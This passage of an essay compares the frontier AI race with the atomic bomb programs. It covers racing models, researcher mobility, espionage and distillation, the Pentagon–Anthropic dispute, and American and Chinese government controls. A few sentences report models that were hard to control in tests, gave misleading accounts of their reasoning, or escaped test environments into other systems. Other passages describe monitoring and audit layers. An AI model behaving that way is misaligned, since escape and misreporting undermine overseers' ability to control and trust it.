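With one competitor almost out, each rival's chance of winning rises from one third to about one half. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, so both slow down a little. By Gan's formulas, their racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent a month.

If the careful lab cuts research to 0.06 percent, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. The same formulas imply that its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe is less likely, while each rival's roughly doubles. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would not do this, but one that also counted the lives saved might.

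A short delay hurts a lab's chances much less. If one of three evenly matched labs finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33 to about 31 percent. This may help explain why Anthropic could accept its delay so soon after telling investors that it would not slow down alone.

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, so they cannot slow down for a while to see whether anyone follows. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge.

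In the simplest case, with a constant hazard once the firms are ahead of safety, keeping pace with safety pays both of them better than racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the hazard, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing to the speed of safety progress. In an invented example, if profits would grow by 1 percent a month and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, pacing is better when the hazard of racing exceeds half a percent a month.

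Each firm might still be tempted to pull ahead, but it is discouraged because its rival would race to catch up, so the lead would be temporary and the danger would grow. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is low enough, the firms always race. At intermediate levels they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

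To slow down together, labs need to agree that the danger is high. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan, but a competitor with a much lower estimate could see no reason to slow down. Labs also need to see each other's progress. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes exceeding the agreed pace more attractive. Outside evaluators could help if competitors learned and trusted their findings.

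### When the original reason for racing has gone

Governments have a better record of stopping than private laboratories. F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons program soon after becoming president in 1989, and the country dismantled its six finished bombs. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, which largely removed the government's main reason for having the bombs. It may also have wanted to keep them from a future Black-led government. De Klerk did not need the consent of customers or investors, and no rival stood to gain if South Africa gave up. The Manhattan Project's leaders had the same kind of authority in late 1944, but they were still at war and had found other uses for the bomb.

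Companies have left the AI race for commercial reasons, but no leading lab has left because of the danger. Inflection AI, a well-funded start-up, stopped competing to build the most capable models after Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but also that authoritarian states must not build it first.

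If American intelligence found the equivalent of the Strasbourg papers, showing that China had no hope of building advanced AI, Anthropic would lose one of its reasons to hurry. It would still have American competitors, $895 billion in commitments and the hope of curing diseases. The US government could more easily stop a program it had started only to beat China, unless the people in charge, like Groves, had already found another enemy.

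## Employees, secrets and what rivals learn

OpenAI's staff could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Hardly anyone on the Manhattan Project had that kind of leverage. The scientists had no rival employer to go to, and many of the technicians were soldiers, who could not resign.

### How the bomb projects held their workers

The average scientific or technical employee at Los Alamos was under thirty, and so at risk of being drafted. The Army could not tell local draft boards why the project needed these people. In May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment, which assigned drafted machinists, engineers and science students to the project. These soldiers made up a third of the scientific staff at Los Alamos by mid-1944 and half of the laboratory's personnel by July 1945.

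The soldiers in the detachment at Los Alamos worked the same hours as the civilians beside them but slept in sixty-man barracks, and a private's basic pay was $50 a month. For security reasons the Army would not let them apply for officer training. After the war it offered them an early discharge if they stayed in their jobs for six months as civilians. One of the machinists recalled that almost everyone in the detachment accepted.

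Civilians had little bargaining power either. The federal government froze most wages in October 1942. University scientists who moved to Los Alamos generally kept their old salaries, adjusted from an academic year to twelve months, and some technicians from industry earned more than scientists with doctorates. Workers in essential war industries needed a certificate of release to change employers, but construction workers left in large numbers anyway. DuPont hired about 94,000 of them at Hanford for a workforce that peaked at about 45,000.

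People who knew what the project was for lived under closer guard. Los Alamos was behind a fence, and censors read its residents' letters. But Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax compartmentalisation inside the laboratory, because scientists solved problems faster when they could discuss them. Scientists with a white badge could enter the restricted Technical Area and attend a weekly talk about the whole project.

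In the early years, residents of Arzamas-16's closed town needed permission to leave, even for a holiday. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that when the prisoners who built much of the site finished their sentences, the authorities exiled them to remote regions, where they could not tell anyone about the site. Eminent scientists had more protection, but Kapitsa lost the directorship of his own institute in 1946, after his quarrel with Beria.

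### Pay and job moves at the AI labs

Most employees of American AI labs work "at will", so they can quit or be dismissed at any time. Many labs are in California, where a law from 1872 voids most non-compete agreements, which are contracts that stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some of its London staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

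A Californian lab has to persuade people to stay, usually with shares that they receive in stages over several years and forfeit if they leave early. Competitors can outbid it. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that Meta was making such offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus of that size, according to 宁明亮Seerning's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026).

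The largest reported offer was Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The package could have been worth up to $1.5 billion if Meta's shares did well, about 5 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's prices. Tulloch refused it, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms and resigned in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

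宁明亮Seerning argues that companies base such offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person instead. If so, the race raises researchers' pay. General Groves had no rival bidder, so he could hire a Nobel laureate for a professor's salary. But according to OODA Loop, Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that people were staying anyway.

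Two sets of figures support him. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, an investment firm, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes how Zeki Data, a British company, later tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The table combines both sets. Zeki's hiring ratio for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, and the other two ratios are from 2025.

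| Lab | Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in technical staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |

A fast-growing lab will have many hires per departure even if its staff leave often. But growth does not explain all of Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI. If both labs grew at their usual rates in 2025, departures that year equaled about 7 percent of Anthropic's technical staff at the start of the year and about 21 percent of OpenAI's.

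Growth does explain another striking figure. The median researcher at Anthropic has been there for only 0.8 years, according to 宁明亮Seerning, who also puts the growth of its research staff at about 150 percent. A lab growing steadily at that rate would have a median of about 0.76 years even if nobody ever left. Meta is different, since it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. (Zeki counted three hires for every departure at Meta in 2025, but it included engineers and covered a different period.)

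### When researchers take ideas to a rival

According to Nolan, 25 percent of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of each other. Departing employees cannot lawfully take documents with them, but they still remember which experiments failed.

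Economists have studied how employees spread knowledge between companies in older industries. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer firms around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread what they knew. Later research confirmed that computer workers changed jobs unusually often in Silicon Valley, but it did not measure how much knowledge they took with them.

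There is some suggestive evidence that hiring can help an AI laboratory catch up. Meta had fallen behind when it began its hiring campaign in 2025, and by September 2026 it had released competitive models, according to 凤凰网. But it had also spent heavily on computing power and could read its competitors' published research, so the new staff may explain only part of its progress.

Shrinking leads could make labs more or less cautious. In Gan's formula for the racing hurdle, κ measures how much each month of lead improves a lab's odds. If staff moves halved κ, the hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 4.5 percent a month, and labs would slow down because they would expect any future lead to leak away too. In Armstrong's model with public information, however, a smaller gap between the top two teams leaves the leader less room for safety, because teams can still win outright by cutting corners. Gan's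 case is closer to an industry in which people move all the time, and Armstrong's to a sudden loss of one important team to a close rival.

The labs have responded with more secrecy. In 2025 DeepMind began holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, and OpenAI limited which employees could discuss or see work on certain new models, much as Groves had done. This has a drawback, because many researchers want to publish. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's hiring position worsened around the time it tightened its publication rules, although former staff also blamed commercial pressure and the chance of valuable shares elsewhere.

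### What staff can demand

A researcher whom every lab wants to hire can disagree with the chief executive quite safely. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several cases in which such researchers seem to have changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also came to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees said they had helped bring this about. An investor in OpenAI said AI companies had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

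Some of these changes might have happened anyway. Curi says executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI and wanted to shape regulations they could no longer prevent. OpenAI attributed its policies to what it was seeing in its own technology.

Employees do not always use their influence to slow development. OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back Altman when they had a share sale to protect. Employees' victories can also be temporary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

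Leverage is also limited to a small group of employees. When OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information in October 2026, it did not seem to fear a mass departure. Anthropic expects AI models to take over more of researchers' work, which would make even the best researchers easier to replace. The technicians of the Special Engineer Detachment also had some rare skills, but they were soldiers and could face a court martial if they stopped work.

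### New labs founded by people who left

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now worth more than OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The founders of Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence came from DeepMind. In August 2026, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues left to start Discovery Loop.

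Founders often leave because they think they would build AI more responsibly, but their start-ups can become new participants in the race. Adding a fourth equal lab to Gan's example would raise the racing hurdle from 8.3 to about 12 percent a month. Most start-ups, however, are far from equal to the existing labs. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, which would cover Anthropic's operating costs for about six days. Start-ups also lose people to the companies their founders left. Two of Tulloch's co-founders at Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI and then to Google and Meta.

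People who left Los Alamos also helped create new bomb programs, but only with a government behind them. William Penney, a British physicist who had worked there, led the project that gave Britain its bomb in 1952. Edward Teller left in 1951, dissatisfied with progress on the hydrogen bomb, and campaigned for a second American weapons laboratory. The government opened one at Livermore, California, the next year. The two laboratories competed for missions, but the government paid for both and owned every weapon they designed.

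### Dissent in Chicago and at the AI labs

Joseph Rotblat, who had joined Los Alamos with a group of British scientists, decided to leave in late 1944, when he heard that Germany had given up on the bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. After he showed that their evidence was false, they let him go on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure did not slow the work or lead anyone else to leave.

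In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and it passed through Groves's office before reaching Stimson's on 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. Oppenheimer had discouraged Teller from circulating it at Los Alamos. The Army kept the petition secret after the war.

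Szilard's doubts were common in Chicago. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, had a colleague poll 150 of its scientists that July. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, and 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. But the laboratory had finished most of its work by then, so a strike there could hardly have delayed the bomb.

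An AI researcher who objects can reach far more people. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, and more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since backed a petition for pacing, according to Curi.

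Speaking out can still cost employees money. Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, or become his to keep, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing even vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition after a public outcry.

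Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers. The law also requires large labs to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It does not protect leaks to journalists.

Journalists hear from worried employees anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had given misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.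 Several employees feared executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so hurt the company, and pointed to its recent training delay. It is unclear how many employees share the fears Mills described, because people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Compton's poll was a better guide to opinion in Chicago, but the public could not read it in time to make a difference.

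### Atomic spies

A state program may not keep its secrets any better than a company would. The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, the country most able to use the information.

Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and a committed communist who came to Los Alamos with the British in 1944. Groves relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb that Arzamas-16 later copied, so compartmentalisation could not keep the design from him, and he gave it to a Soviet courier in June 1945. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, offered to help Soviet intelligence in 1944, at 19, because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The Army drafted Hall into the Special Engineer Detachment while he was working there, but military discipline did not stop him or David Greenglass,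 a machinist in the same detachment who supplied sketches of bomb parts.

Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other's spying, so Soviet scientists could compare their reports and trust the details that matched. David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. The FBI identified Hall the same year, but he never faced trial, partly because the evidence came from decoded Soviet telegrams that the US government wanted to keep secret.

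Soviet secrecy was much more effective. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. Fear, closed towns and a lack of Western spies in the right places all helped. It is less clear whether better information would have calmed or alarmed the United States, since in race models it can do either.

### Stolen files, model weights and distillation

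AI companies have had spies too. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. To avoid detection, he pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

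Ding's files would have helped a competitor build its own computing systems. Stealing model weights would be worse for a lab, because the thief would have the finished model. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb in 1945 but still needed four years and enormous factories to make one. Weights are also easy to move, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than were needed to train it, and would not necessarily learn how to train its successor.

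One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives a security team time to notice. A speed limit does not help if someone authorised to have the weights leaks them. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week they were available to anyone online.

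A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and it learned to follow instructions in a similar way. Researchers at Berkeley then found that such imitations copied a strong model's style much better than its knowledge, so a developer that relies on distillation still needs a good model to start from.

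Larger attempts to learn from a rival's model may achieve more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of this traffic involved coding and the use of software tools, two of Claude's main selling points. A lab can block suspicious accounts and hide its models' step-by-step reasoning, but its customers must still be able to read the answers.

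Weapons laboratories had no customers, but outsiders could still learn from their bomb tests. Within days of the first Soviet test, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it, and scientists concluded from the dust that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb. An AI lab could protect itself from distillation by keeping its best models for internal use, which some employees already favour for safety reasons, according to Mills. But it would lose the sales that help pay for its computing power.

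## How far governments control each kind of racer

Starting a private competitor to Los Alamos would have been illegal after 1946. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later. The Commission also owned nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore, and nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons.

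Congress controlled knowledge just as tightly. A document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Under the 1946 Act, however, information about making atomic weapons or fissile material was secret from its creation, or "born secret" as lawyers call it, unless the Commission released it. In the government's view, this applied even to a bomb design that a private citizen worked out without seeing an official file.

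Some of the people under these controls helped shape them. In 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and Congress created a civilian commission instead. But Congress also made the secrecy rules stricter than the scientists wanted, after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

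The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the government's nuclear monopoly so that companies could develop nuclear power. Companies could now own reactors and patent civilian inventions, but they needed separate permits to build and run the reactors. The government still owned the reactor fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The act also let the government share more information with allies.

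Nuclear weapons remained a state monopoly, and information about them was still classified from the moment it was created. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, when a newspaper published similar information. Even this strict law could no longer keep the basic ideas secret, but the state still controlled the materials needed to build a bomb.

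### American levers over AI labs

An American AI lab needs no federal licence to train or sell a model. The government has other ways to influence labs, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | What the government can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Make labs disclose large training runs and test results | Required from 2023 until January 2025 |
| Testing | Examine models before their release | Voluntary |
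| Procurement | Set conditions for contracts, or stop buying | Used against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Export controls | Restrict foreign sales of chips or models | Used for chips since 2022 |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept government orders and fill them first | Used to require reports in 2023; threatened against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Equity stake | Own shares, perhaps with a veto over some decisions | Discussed since 2026 |
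| Seizure | Take over a lab | Never used |

President Biden introduced the reporting requirement in an executive order, and President Trump revoked it, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The Biden administration also issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced model weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Restrictions on chip exports have lasted longer, but they mainly slow Chinese labs rather than American ones.

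Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to get military supplies from private factories. The act is better suited to speeding up production than to slowing it down. It is uncertain whether the government could use the act to demand a product that a company does not normally sell, such as an AI model without its usual restrictions.

Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By the Cato Institute's count, the administration already held stakes in about 20 companies. How much control a stake brings depends on its terms. The government's single "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto some plant closures. A similar share in an AI lab could let the government veto training runs, whereas ordinary shares might only give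 it a reason to want the lab to grow.

Seizing a private AI laboratory would be much harder. In April 1952 Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Even with permission from Congress, the government would have to pay the owners. Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion is about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

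Most of these levers help the government learn about AI or obtain more of it. Only the strongest could give it direct authority over how fast a lab trains its next model, and the government has not used those.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not believe Claude was reliable enough for either. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

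These restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon could have broken the agreement without Anthropic knowing, but it wanted the restrictions removed.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

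Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The law Hegseth cited allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Congress passed it out of concern about foreign attacks on military computers. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum in which an official complained, among other things, that the company had been hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

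The government soon retreated from Hegseth's broadest claim. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. It has done well in San Francisco and badly in Washington:

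- **San Francisco.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under defence-procurement law on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process.
- **Washington.** On 8 April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the designation under general procurement law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A divided panel upheld that designation in September. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported.

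Even Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but in her view it could not turn its decision not to buy into a boycott by thousands of other companies. If her ruling survives, the government's power over a lab as a buyer will be roughly that of a very large customer.

That power also depends on competition among labs. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI was ready to take the work. But in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks, despite Trump's order. A lab with a clearly better model can therefore resist its government more easily, which gives it another reason to stay ahead.

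The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and neither side proposed that Anthropic develop its models more slowly. The harshest action the US government has taken against an AI lab was an attempt to remove safety restrictions.

### Thirty days before release

Anthropic's Mythos model also changed the government's approach to testing. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so officials had to consider what would happen when another company built something similar. Some officials talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

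The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much weaker. Under it, the NSA develops classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing system.

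The 30 days were a compromise between a May draft that allowed up to 90 days and the 14 days that some people in the industry wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

Anthropic had prepared Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, when the government directed it to restrict access temporarily. Officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave no public details. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June commentary in the Cairo Review, argues that the episode did not settle who has the authority to delay a model that its developer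 considers ready.

Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly alerted the government. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic gave it no say over the model's release, but Amazon could still influence the release because it knew how customers were using the model and could call the White House. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become unofficial regulators of AI.

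The restriction on Fable 5 was a stronger intervention than anything in the June order, and it came without a new law. But it applied to one model for a short time, and it restricted public access rather than research, so Anthropic could keep training its next model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed cases in which models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. The companies agreed to set up four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

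1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor assesses the controls from outside.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the whole system.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

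*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a government task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October. In December, the task force agreed on the first deadlines with the six companies. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
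|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under laws that punish false accounts.

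The accord may make models safer, but it doesn't limit how fast labs develop them. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the racing model to estimate the effect of leaving speed unregulated. If audits led all three labs to raise the share of their computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, each month of delay would prevent less danger, so the labs would have less reason to wait. They would put all their remaining computing power into research, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs devoted the same share to safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

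Audits might instead help researchers get more from the computing power they already use for safety. The labs would again respond by going faster, and Gan finds that this would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. These figures depend on the same invented scenario as the rest of the model, and they don't measure how well audits work. Still, labs could plausibly use some of the benefit of better safety to move faster, much as drivers may speed up on a safer road.

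### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government has stronger powers over its labs than the US government has, and it uses some of them routinely. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Regulators test how models answer politically sensitive questions. These rules give the state a veto over public release, which American officials have only improvised. But the veto does not cover models used only inside a company, and regulators have focused more on censorship than on catastrophic risk.

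The Chinese state also influences the computing resources that labs use to train their models. City governments subsidise computing power for AI companies, and Beijing encourages large state-owned companies to build data centres and rent out capacity. In 2025 regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, partly to build up domestic suppliers.

The Chinese government's push for independence from American suppliers can slow a lab down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model came out late. The government was willing to accept some delay, but a company that cared only about winning would probably have used Nvidia's chips from the start.

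Procurement is a gentler form of control. Government offices and state-owned companies are important customers, and the national "AI Plus" plan encourages them to use AI across industry and public services. A lab that wants their business has good reason to follow official priorities even without being ordered to.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Like the American controls, the draft would restrict who may have the technology but would not limit how quickly labs develop it.

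The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it gives Beijing little reason to take over a lab. The government needs talented engineers and competition between companies, and it could lose both by turning labs into government offices.

### Whether Chinese labs are state programs in all but name

Some American analysts believe that China's private AI labs are already effectively nationalised. One can check this by asking whether the government owns, funds and directs the labs, as it would a state weapons program.

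The Chinese government does not own the leading labs, and state investors hold only a small stake in DeepSeek. State-backed funds also hold shares of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of some large internet companies, including one of Alibaba's. Even shares this small can bring a board seat or special rights, but they were designed mainly to control online content.

Most of the money is private too, although the state's share of DeepSeek's outside funding grew sharply in 2026. It is harder to say how far the state directs the labs. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Chinese military suppliers also use DeepSeek's models, but that alone is weak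 evidence that the lab is helping them, since anyone can download the models. Outsiders would probably not see most of the help a Chinese lab gave the military.

DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a weapons program. The Soviet government would almost certainly not have let Arzamas-16 publish its bomb designs, because American scientists could have copied them.

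The better argument for the claim is that Beijing could take control quickly if it wanted to. In November 2020 regulators stopped the IPO of Ant Group, a financial company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest in history at the time. Ma had criticised the regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. Neither Ant nor its investors had a realistic way to fight the decision, whereas Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won half of its case.

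Chinese labs are private companies under a government that can stop them. In the race models, they have much the same commercial motives as American labs, but the government has the authority to impose a common rule on all the Chinese labs. So far Beijing has shown little sign of wanting to use that authority to slow them down.

### Promises between governments

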